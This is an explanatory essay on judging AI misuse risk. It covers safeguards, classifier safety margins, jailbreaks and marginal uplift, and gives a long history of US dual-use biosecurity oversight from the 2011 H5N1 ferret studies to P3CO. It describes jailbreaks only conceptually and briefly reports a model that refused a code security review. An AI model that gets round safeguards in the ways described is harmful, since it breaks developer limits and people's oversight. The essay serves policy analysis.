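# Telling a safety failure from an intended dual-use capability in frontier AI models

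## What can fail: the capability, the limit on it, or neither

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It can write software, read scientific papers and plan experiments. Many of its capabilities are dual-use, meaning they are useful for legitimate work but could also be used to cause serious harm. For example, someone who runs a software system might give the model a few thousand lines of the system's code and ask it to "find and fix the flaws in this code". They can use the answer to repair the system. An intruder with a copy of the code can send the same request, get the same answer, and use it to break into any machine whose owner has not yet made the repairs.

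In June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues, then agreed to fix it when asked, according to the security researcher Kate Moussouris (quoted in Willison, 2026).

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher needs this information, but someone who wants to alter a virus to evade antibodies might need it too. How harmful the question is depends on who is asking and why, and the model usually has only the user's word for both. It may therefore turn away a researcher by refusing or help someone create a more evasive virus by answering.

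The term "dual-use" has an older sense in export law, where it covers goods with both commercial and military applications. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) found no standard definition for AI, and many of the experts interviewed for it thought the existing definitions were too vague.

A developer cannot see who sends each message, so it has to choose one response for everyone likely to send it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, suggests imagining the same message from 1,000 different users. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm. The model can help with others even if most senders intend harm, because the harm they could do is small or the other senders benefit a lot.

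### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from misusing a capability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set: the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, checks users' identities, screens inputs and outputs, bans accounts that repeatedly make dangerous requests, and pays outsiders to report weaknesses. The protection comes mainly from training and screening. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that both are imperfect because free-form text is hard to check against a policy and a model may respond differently to the same input at different times.

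Classifiers do this screening. They are smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A block doesn't necessarily end the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, when a biology classifier is triggered on Fable 5, the system passes the request to a model with less biological ability.

Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and a developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wider margin produces more false positives (legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks). Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

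A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards were meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as one that rewrites any question to get the answer a model without safeguards would have given. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. If that is right, how much a jailbreak unlocks and how much effort it takes matter more than whether one exists.

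### Three questions and three outcomes

When a model has helped someone do harm, or looks as if it could, it helps to separate three questions that people tend to argue about together: what the model can do, which uses its developer meant to block, and whether the block held. Tests of the model with its safeguards switched off are evidence of what it can do, the developer's published rules show which uses it meant to block, and attempts by hired testers to get past the safeguards show whether the block holds.

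An alarming capability is not in itself a failure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes danger from misalignment, which means behavior that departs from what developers and users intended. A model can obey its user and still be dangerous, for example by helping a criminal. The series also holds that a capability becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm.

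Answers to the three questions lead to three outcomes.

**The limit was in the wrong place.** The developer allowed a use that it should have blocked, and the model worked exactly as designed. Better classifiers will not help here, because they would enforce the same bad rule more faithfully. The developer has to redraw the limit. (A limit can also be too tight. That costs legitimate users a good deal, but it is a different fault from giving harmful help.)

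**The limit was right but did not hold.** The developer meant to block the use, but a user got through with a jailbreak or because the classifier missed the request. The remedy is a stronger safeguard. The content of the answer matters here too. A jailbreak that reaches only into the safety margin breaches the limit but does not necessarily release anything harmful, which is what Anthropic said of the finding that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026.

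**Someone abused a permitted function.** No safeguard failed, and blocking the function would have done more harm than good. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the example of phishing, which means luring people by email to a malicious link or attachment. The email may be ordinary. The malicious content is in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They would defend against phishing where it reaches people, with email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

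Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that this is too general, because some measures work best in the model and others in the system around it. The original essay leaves room for that in a note, which accepts that many developers reasonably refuse all requests for nude images, although a model cannot tell whether the person depicted consented, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. The model lacks context in both cases, but refusing all emails would block far more legitimate use. So whether a case is an abused function or a limit drawn too loosely depends on an estimate of how much legitimate use a tighter limit would have blocked.

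### Why the developer's intention does not settle it

A developer that says it intended a model's behavior has explained which uses it wanted to block, but it may still have chosen badly. If intent alone decided what counts as a safety failure, a company could eliminate its safety failures by declaring every harmful use permitted.

Companies sometimes conclude that a design was a mistake even though it worked as they intended. Fable 5 launched with safeguards, invisible to users, against its use in developing frontier language models. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize", a spokesperson said. The complaints were about a restriction, but a design that allows harmful help can also work as intended and still be a mistake.

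Developers also have an incentive not to look too hard for ways to misuse their models. AI Snake Oil points out that a developer who does may find a misuse it cannot prevent, and would then have to admit to knowingly releasing a model with that use. A developer's account of what it intended is therefore weak evidence about whether the limit is in the right place. Better evidence is how much the model adds to people's ability to do harm and to do good.

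### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with everything else already available. That "everything else" (search engines, textbooks, ordinary software, perhaps other AI models) is the baseline. For a given harmful project,

marginal uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the baseline alone.

If an attacker succeeds 30% of the time with the model and 28% without it, the uplift is two percentage points, even if the model's output looks impressive. The uplift also depends on the attacker. CSIS compares an actor's existing money, skill and equipment to rungs on a ladder, with AI supplying some of the missing ones. A novice may lack a rung that a state laboratory has had for decades.

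To get from uplift to harm, multiply:

added expected harm = number of people who try × marginal uplift × harm per success.

This is a simplified form of the model in Clymer and colleagues, who average the chance of success over the different amounts of time people are willing to spend and treat safeguards as adding to the time needed. Someone who could reach a given chance of success with 100 hours on an unguarded model needs those 100 hours plus the time it takes to get past the safeguards, and some people will give up first. A good safeguard therefore lowers the chance of success back toward the baseline, and a jailbreak undoes that reduction. If the developer never blocked the use, there was no reduction to undo.

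The short formula treats the number of people who try as fixed, but a model may change that too. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* asks whether attacks would multiply once one kind became very profitable. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) let AI alter four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They built nine attack scenarios from the judgments of human experts and of language models simulating experts. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven scenarios, and no single quantity explained most of the rise.

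Estimates like these are rough. The nine cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted on one scenario disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures. Even so, an imprecise estimate can be large enough to matter. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite-level exploits, programs that spread from machine to machine destroying data would plausibly cause billions of dollars in additional damage a year.

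*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added harm in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The harm should be weighed against the benefit to legitimate users, which should be calculated the same way, by multiplying the number of such users by what each gains beyond the baseline.

### How a change of baseline can flip the verdict

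Suppose that in a year 200 people would try to use a model that finds software flaws for break-ins, while 20,000 system owners would use it for repairs. Each successful break-in would cost the victims $500,000. All these figures are invented.

| | Baseline without any AI model | Baseline with a rival's model already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chance with the baseline alone | 2% | 11% |
| Attacker's chance with the new model | 12% | 12% |
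| Added harm per year | 200 × 0.10 × $500,000 = $10 million | 200 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $1 million |
| Added benefit per legitimate user | $300 | $100 |
| Added benefit per year | $6 million | $2 million |
| Verdict | Block the function | Allow it |

Both columns describe the same model. Its net effect is harmful compared with a world without AI, but beneficial compared with a world that already contains the rival.

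The rival's model does not automatically change the verdict, because defenders can use it too. The example assumes that attackers switch freely to any tool that works, while many system owners stay with a supplier they already have a contract with and so keep some of the benefit. If owners could switch just as easily, their gain might also shrink tenfold, to $30 each. The benefit would then be $600,000 against $1 million of harm, and the verdict would still be "block".

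The rival's release caused the missing $9 million of harm, along with $4 million of benefit. That harm is now part of the baseline, so the second developer does not have to count it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a new capability. Every scanner detects it today, so the same jailbreak would add nothing. The model's behavior is the same in both cases, but the assessment changes because "the baseline moved".

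The up-to-date baseline seems right for judging a single release, since refusing what everyone can get elsewhere protects few people. But it can mislead over a series of releases. Suppose each developer asks only whether its own model adds less than $1.5 million of harm. Ten releases that each raise the attacker's chance of success by one percentage point would all pass. Together they would raise it from 2% to 12%, adding the same $10 million of harm that failed the test when added in one step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

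*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines developers can choose from: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Of the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to competitors' models in some way. Williams and colleagues doubt that a competitor's model is a safe baseline even for a single release, because a company can easily overrate a rival's model or underrate its safeguards, and because two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either alone. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

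US draft guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also takes a marginal approach to risk, so the choice of baseline matters to regulators. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI models, and recommends that they state which baseline they use. Otherwise, an outsider who reads that a model adds little risk cannot tell which column of the table the developer used.

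## The 2011 bird flu papers and the list of experiments of concern

Biologists had to decide what to do about useful but dangerous knowledge long before AI developers did. In 2001, an Australian laboratory trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for wild mice altered the mousepox virus and found that the new version killed even some immunized animals. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes the resulting worry that the published technique might also make smallpox deadlier. Later that year, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news offices and politicians, and what biologists publish became a question of national security.

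The main US response was the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report after Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee behind it. The committee proposed that experts review seven kinds of experiment before scientists carried them out, or at least before they published them in full. These were experiments that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective
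2. make a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) resistant to useful drugs
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe virulent
4. make a pathogen spread more easily
5. change which species a pathogen can infect
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
7. help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

These classes covered work on any microbe. Researchers would say on a form whether their project fell into one of them. Their institution's biosafety committee would review projects first and send hard cases to a national committee. The aim was to get scientists and the government talking, which the National Academies preferred to banning areas of research.

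The committee relied on journals and scientists to police themselves on publication. It recognized that other scientists need a paper's methods section to check its results, and that a weapons program could use the same section to repeat them. The committee also expected that its list would need to be expanded over time.

It also recommended a national advisory board, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Almost any life-science research could conceivably serve a harmful purpose, so in 2007 the board defined a smaller category, dual use research of concern (DURC). This is research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

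For several years the category was little used. Successive administrations gave no official response to the board's framework, and journals that screened papers for similar dangers rarely found any. Rappert reports that the American Society for Microbiology sent only 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. The publisher of *Nature* identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them for that reason.

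### The two ferret studies

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. Anthony Fauci, who then led infectious disease research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), testified that about 600 human cases had been confirmed since 2003 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). Nearly 60% of those patients had died. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it ever could.

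Two NIH-funded teams looked for genetic changes that would let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams tested their viruses on ferrets, the standard animal model for human flu. Kawaoka's team used a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus, which the advisory board later considered less dangerous than Fouchier's virus.

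Both teams succeeded, and in 2011 they submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The public heard about the work in alarming terms, partly from Fouchier, who called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

The experiments had gone as planned and produced the intended results, so the dispute was about how much to limit sharing them. The government asked the NSABB for advice, but the board had no power to stop publication.

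The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the "methodological and other details that could enable replication". NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced this advice in December. The government agreed and passed it on as a non-binding recommendation. It also said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The proposal thus had two levels of access, with the general conclusions open to everyone and the details open to flu researchers and health officials.

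### Why the board reversed itself

The second level was never created. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both sat on the board, write in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that *Science* and *Nature* would accept the advice only if there was a mechanism for selective sharing. They write that when the board met again in March 2012, officials told members that cutting material from the papers would trigger export controls and that selective sharing was not feasible. That left a choice between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) adds that the government could not have required anyone to withhold the material.

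The evidence had changed too. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu researchers, had heard new data from both teams and preferred publishing the full papers later to publishing redacted versions sooner. Both teams then revised their manuscripts. According to Patterson's (2012) NIH slides, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the main clarification to Fouchier's paper was that the altered virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air, contrary to what many people had believed.

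The board now unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's revised paper after some further clarifications. The government accepted the advice in April, and both papers came out that year.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought that the papers would not enable near-term misuse, that the information could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" and that the benefits would come slowly.

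Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board and one of the dissenters, made a more serious charge. He wrote to NIH that the meeting had been biased toward finding a way "out of this difficult situation". Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, agreed that the witness list leaned toward scientists with an interest in publishing their work, but thought this had done no harm. Fauci disputed many of Osterholm's points, especially his claim that the security briefing was weak. CIDRAP News, which is published by the center Osterholm directed, reported both responses in *Senate committee seeks answers in H5N1 study debate* (2012).

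A member who still preferred to withhold the details could reasonably vote for full publication once the only alternative was to publish nothing. The reversal therefore does not by itself show that the board thought the December limit was in the wrong place. The board's text supports this reading. It again called for controlled access to sensitive findings, and it warned that Fouchier's paper should not include anything that would help someone build a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between mammals.

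### What the methods added for attackers and defenders

Under the December advice, an attacker could have read the conclusions but not the details. The conclusions alone would have revealed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which had been uncertain before. The general techniques were not secret, and the board described them as "well-known". The full papers added the particular mutations and the route to them, which could save a capable laboratory a good deal of searching.

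How much that was worth depended partly on biology. The majority believed that the published mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air. If so, an attacker who followed the paper would still lack the most important part. The minority thought Fouchier's virus appeared as pathogenic as the natural strain it came from, in which case the attacker would lack little. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains. The two sides therefore disagreed more about what virus this recipe would produce than about how useful a recipe would be.

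How much the papers could have helped an attacker also depends on the attacker's skill. Rappert notes that the newest research is often the most sophisticated and expensive, which raises doubts about whether anyone else could reproduce it. A novice would probably have gained little from either paper, and a first-rate state laboratory might have produced the same results without them. Groups in between would have gained the most, but the public record does not show how many existed or what they wanted. The board heard a classified security briefing, which Keim said left many members with the impression that full publication carried no increased risk. Outsiders cannot check the basis for that impression.

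Health officials could get a list of mutations to look for in samples from birds and people. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that his team had been able to explain how few changes a key protein in circulating H5N1 viruses needed. The majority thought such knowledge could also help governments choose vaccine strains and decide how large a stockpile to keep.

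The dissenters had a good reply to this. Wild viruses might evolve along a different path from the laboratory ones, so watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones. The surveillance system of the time was also too weak to detect a highly transmissible strain before it had spread, so knowing the mutations would have been little use as a warning.

Some of the benefit of publishing the papers was diplomatic. In 2011, after three years of difficult negotiations, the World Health Assembly had adopted a fragile agreement on sharing flu virus samples. Keim feared that the United States would endanger the agreement if it appeared to keep useful health information to itself. Withholding a less informative paper would have carried much the same risk, so this benefit did not come from what the papers contained.

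Nobody on either side published a calculation, but a simple one shows why they found it so hard to agree. The 1918 flu killed at least 50 million people. A paper that raised the chance of a comparable pandemic by one in a million would add 50 expected deaths, and one that raised it by one in a thousand would add 50,000. An expert who calls a paper "not immediately enabling" could have either number in mind, and the decision to publish could well depend on which.

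### Fifteen agents and seven effects

On the first day of the board's March meeting, the government issued a policy for the research it funded or carried out itself. Patterson describes a test with three steps:

1. Does the project involve any of 15 listed agents and toxins?
2. Does it produce, aim to produce, or seem reasonably likely to produce any of seven listed effects?
3. If so, does it meet the definition of DURC?

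The 15 entries included highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola virus, foot-and-mouth disease virus, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and the two forms of smallpox virus, each counted as a separate entry. The list followed the top tier of the country's existing rules on dangerous pathogens, according to *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification*.

The seven effects closely resembled the Fink report's seven classes. The policy combined drug resistance and evasion of detection into a single item. It no longer listed weaponization as a separate class, but it covered changes that made an agent more stable or easier to disseminate. It also added two effects, making a population more susceptible to an agent and bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent, though the second applied only if the agent was already one of the 15.

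The more important change was that reviewers under the 2012 policy started with the agent and considered an experiment's effect only if the agent met the first criterion. The Fink report had classified experiments by their effect, whatever the microbe, and had included work that made a harmless microbe virulent.

When a project met all three tests, the funding agency weighed its risks and benefits and agreed on a plan to reduce the risks. The plan could change the experiment, add security measures or limit how the scientists communicated their results. In extreme cases the agency could classify the work or refuse to pay for it. It could also ask for voluntary redaction, which the board had wanted in December 2011. The White House science office told the National Academies that, as of June 2017, no agency had reported using that option.

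Researchers could still choose to withhold details themselves. In 2013, a team that had found a new type of botulinum toxin, for which there was no effective antitoxin, withheld the toxin's genetic sequence from publication until a treatment existed. The team first consulted federal agencies and then got the journal's consent. There was no dispute over access like the one in 2011, because the team itself wanted the limit.

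Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the 2012 policy would have caught the two ferret studies at the funding stage. He calls the policy broader and shallower than the problem that prompted it. It covered many agents besides bird flu, but it held work that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than work with far smaller consequences.

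The NSABB had debated the bird flu papers, but a new version of its charter in April 2012 removed its standing power to review and give guidance on specific experiments. Funding agencies would apply the list instead.

### What the first reviews caught

Fauci gave the Senate NIH's first results that month. The agency found DURC concerns in 10 of 381 projects that it funded at outside institutions and in none of 404 projects in its own laboratories. Seven of the 10 involved influenza. The Department of Homeland Security's witness placed between 5 and 10 of its 225 research projects in the highest tier of concern.

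According to Rappert, all 785 of the NIH projects used high-consequence pathogens or toxins. Reviewers cleared about 99% of them. If NIH had judged every project that used a dangerous agent to be dangerous, it would have been wrong 775 times, at least by its reviewers' standards.

The second step can also flag some harmless work. Suppose a team adapts a listed virus to infect mice so that it can test a vaccine on them. Changing which species the virus can infect is one of the seven effects, even if the change makes the virus no more dangerous to people. Only the third step, where somebody has to think about how others might misuse the result, can clear the project. These false positives lead to a review and some delay, which is much less restrictive than a ban.

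The low count may mean that very little research was dangerous, or reviewers may have overlooked dangerous work. Rappert notes that many scientists know little about misuse, and that the people judging a project tend to assume its benefits while demanding evidence of its risks. In a 2007 survey, nearly one in six of the American life scientists who answered said they had changed their work in some way because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the whole survey, so it cannot show how common this was, but it suggests that some scientists saw dangers that no formal review recorded.

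### Horsepox and the unlisted agents

In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper on the complete synthesis of horsepox virus. Scientists at the University of Alberta in Canada had assembled it from manufactured DNA, using the genetic sequence of a virus taken from a horse in Mongolia in 1976. Horsepox had not been found in the wild since the 1980s. Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to develop a new smallpox vaccine from the virus, paid for the work.

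Horsepox is closely related to smallpox, though it is not a significant disease in humans. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans call their own experiment dual use research of concern (DURC) because any method that can assemble horsepox could also assemble the smallpox virus.

The US policy did not apply to the horsepox experiment because the money was private and the laboratory was abroad. Even if the experiment had been done with a federal grant at an American university, the policy would not have covered it, because horsepox was not one of the 15 listed agents. The item on bringing back extinct viruses covered only those on the list.

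Other well-known experiments show more fully what the list could cover. The synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus in 2005 both predate the policy, as does the mousepox experiment.

| Experiment | Listed agent? | Listed effect? | Would it reach the third step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox made deadly to immunized mice (2001) | No | Yes | No |
| Poliovirus synthesized (2002) | No | No | No |
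| 1918 flu virus reconstructed (2005) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H5N1 made transmissible between ferrets (2011) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Horsepox synthesized (2018) | No | No | No |

The 2012 list would have missed the mousepox experiment that started the debate. It did include the 1918 virus, but as "reconstructed 1918 influenza virus", an entry that could hardly have existed before somebody reconstructed the virus. The mousepox experiment also shows a weakness in the second step, which tests what a project is likely to produce. That test depends on somebody foreseeing the result, and the mousepox result surprised the scientists.

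Whether the horsepox miss did any damage again depends on uplift. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* argues that the horsepox paper would be useful to a group determined to make smallpox, because it explains how the team overcame practical difficulties. It cites Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the World Health Organization on smallpox research, as saying that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. Other virologists saw no major technical advance. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, found no major change in the likelihood that someone would recreate smallpox. He had handled the horsepox paper as the journal's academic editor, so he was defending a decision he had taken part in.

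The benefits were also in dispute. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, judged the scientific case for a horsepox-based vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. If he was right, even a small uplift would have been hard to justify. The US policy did not require a prior review, in which people with the power to change the experiment could have considered these arguments.

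### Are lists worth their blind spots?

The best argument for a list is that ordinary researchers and institutions can use it. A researcher can tell in minutes whether a project involves Ebola virus, and two universities will give the same answer. The definition of DURC is less clear-cut. Patterson told NIH's advisers that applying it was more of a judgment call than applying the rules on animal research or human subjects, and that scientific training did not normally cover misuse. Imperiale and Casadevall think journal editors and local biosafety committees are not able to make the assessment.

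Vague rules can also frighten people away from useful work. In its discussion of secrecy, the Fink report judged that loosely defined categories of sensitive information would do more harm than the accidental publication of something dangerous, because they would discourage research on defenses against biological attack.

A broader review also takes more work. Duke University reported, in a presentation published by COGR, an association of research universities, that it had gone beyond the government's list to look at all its recombinant DNA work and high-risk laboratory research. Duke found that adding synthetic biology would expand the scope significantly and that even identifying the relevant projects would be hard. Still, it concluded that local committees could review dual-use research without formal rules or an agreed definition, a more optimistic view than Imperiale and Casadevall's.

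However, a list drawn up from known threats does not cover new ones. Someone who wanted to avoid review could also easily choose an unlisted relative of a listed agent or find a private sponsor. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* notes that government money now accounts for less than half of life-science funding. The Alberta team had a commercial reason to work on horsepox, so its case is not evidence of evasion, but it shows that a major experiment could fall outside the review requirements.

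The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. A sensible reviewer will let a harmless project go if it is on the list, but a dangerous project left off the list gets no review under the policy, however obvious the danger would be to a reviewer. That is a reason to make the first step broad and leave more to the third, at least while there are enough competent reviewers to handle the extra projects.

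The government extended its oversight to more research before it expanded the list of agents and toxins. A 2014 policy covered privately funded projects at institutions that received federal support for life-science research, but NIH's notice on it still referred to 15 listed agents and toxins. The government did not replace this policy or the earlier one until 2024.

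## Review of gain-of-function research from the 2014 funding pause to the 2026 ban

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories disclosed several accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had handled live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, and a CDC laboratory had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus. These accidents did not involve gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties, but they made it harder to promise that a dangerous virus made in a secure laboratory would stay there.

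The dispute over the bird flu papers had mostly been about who might read them. Now the main worry was that a virus might escape from a lab, which withholding a methods section would not prevent.

On October 17, 2014, the White House halted new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause applied if researchers could reasonably expect an experiment to make the virus deadlier in mammals or better at spreading between them through the respiratory tract. The White House asked teams already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

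The 2014 pause halted 21 projects. NIH then granted exceptions to 10 of them, including work on adapting the MERS virus to mice. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists who want to test a drug in them need a virus that can infect them. Adapting the virus gives it a new function but adds little danger to people. The other 11 projects waited until the pause ended in 2017.

NIH was thus deciding which of the projects it funded were too dangerous to continue, and one of its decisions later became notorious. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. In May 2016 EcoHealth reported that its Chinese partners had built hybrids of SARS-like viruses, and it proposed testing how well the hybrids infected cells and animals. According to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns,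 emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, the grant's managers referred the plan to an internal NIH committee that judged what counted as gain-of-function. NIH let the work proceed on the condition that EcoHealth stop and report immediately if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus.

In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. EcoHealth replied that it had included the result in a 2018 progress report. The episode shows how much NIH's condition relied on the grantee to recognize an alarming result and report it. It does not show where the pandemic came from, because the viruses in these experiments were only distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19.

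### What the commissioned assessment could measure

During the pause, NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of the research. The firm's report, completed in 2016, mostly compared altered viruses with natural strains, because data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes were too poor to estimate absolute probabilities. Gryphon concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research could produce a virus more likely to cause a pandemic than those already in nature. It also found that some of the work, such as making animal models for testing coronavirus treatments, had few good substitutes.

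The NSABB drew on this assessment in May 2016 when it recommended extra oversight for a small subset of experiments and ordinary oversight for the rest.

Comparisons with natural strains help an agency decide which experiments to scrutinize most closely, but they are less useful for deciding whether to fund one, because they don't measure absolute risk. If an altered virus is ten times as risky as the natural strain, its risk still depends on whether the natural strain would cause a laboratory outbreak once in a hundred years or once in a hundred thousand.

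### Could safer experiments give the same knowledge?

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Alison Galvani of Yale attempted an absolute estimate in 2014. They started from past infections among workers in high-containment American laboratories, about two for every 1,000 laboratory-years. For a program of ten laboratories running for ten years:

expected infections = 10 × 10 × 0.002 = 0.2

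chance of at least one infection = 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%

If one such infection in ten led to widespread transmission, the program would have about a 2% chance of starting a pandemic.

Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had done one of the ferret studies, published a very different figure in 2015. He calculated that his own work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. To get this figure, he estimated how much each of his laboratory's precautions, such as sealed equipment and vaccinated staff, would reduce the risk, and multiplied those reductions together.

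Fouchier's figure is the harder of the two to believe because it multiplies the reductions in risk from each precaution, which works only if the precautions fail independently. One badly trained or exhausted worker can defeat several of them at once. Still, an average across many laboratories may well overstate the risk at one with stricter precautions.

Lipsitch's broader argument does not depend on either number. He and others hold that an experiment should get credit only for what it adds to the results of a safer research program with the same budget:

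benefit of the risky experiment = value of what it would reveal − value of what the safer program would reveal.

This applies the reasoning behind marginal uplift to benefits. Lipsitch and Galvani suggested studying single viral proteins that cannot cause an infection, comparing the genomes of strains that have and have not adapted to people, and funding better vaccines.

Fouchier, Kawaoka and other virologists replied that such methods could not replace experiments with whole viruses in live animals. Transmission depends on several genes working together, so a study of one protein can suggest that a mutation matters but cannot show that a whole virus carrying it will spread. Studying natural strains can identify combinations that have already succeeded, but that is too late to provide a warning.

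Much of this disagreement comes from how broadly each side frames the question. The virologists are probably right that nothing can fully replace the ferret experiment for finding which mutations would let H5N1 spread through the air. But its advantage over vaccine research, which competes for the same money, is much less obvious if the goal is to save the most lives in the next flu pandemic.

### The board that saw three projects

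The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a framework called P3CO, short for potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight. It applied to proposed research that could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one made more transmissible or virulent. The pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely among people and to cause serious illness or death, but the framework did not list specific agents. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt.

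A proposal went through four steps:

1. NIH's scientific reviewers judged its merit.
2. The NIH institute that might pay for it decided whether it met the definition.
3. If it did, an HHS board with expertise in science, security, law and ethics reviewed it.
4. The board made a recommendation, and the institute decided whether to fund the project.

The board made Lipsitch's argument one of its criteria, requiring that there be no feasible and equally effective way to answer "the same question" at less risk. This wording favored applicants, because they defined the question in their own proposals.

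In its first four years, the board reviewed only three projects. Two were new flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, and it approved both. The public learned of the approvals from a news report in *Science* in February 2019. HHS did not publish the board's reasoning, so outsiders could not tell how it had answered the question about safer methods.

The second step may explain the low number. The board could consider only proposals that an NIH institute sent it, and the institute would already have judged a proposal worth funding before deciding whether to send it to reviewers who might object. Or perhaps very few proposals met such a demanding definition. Either way, the funder, not the board, did almost all the classifying.

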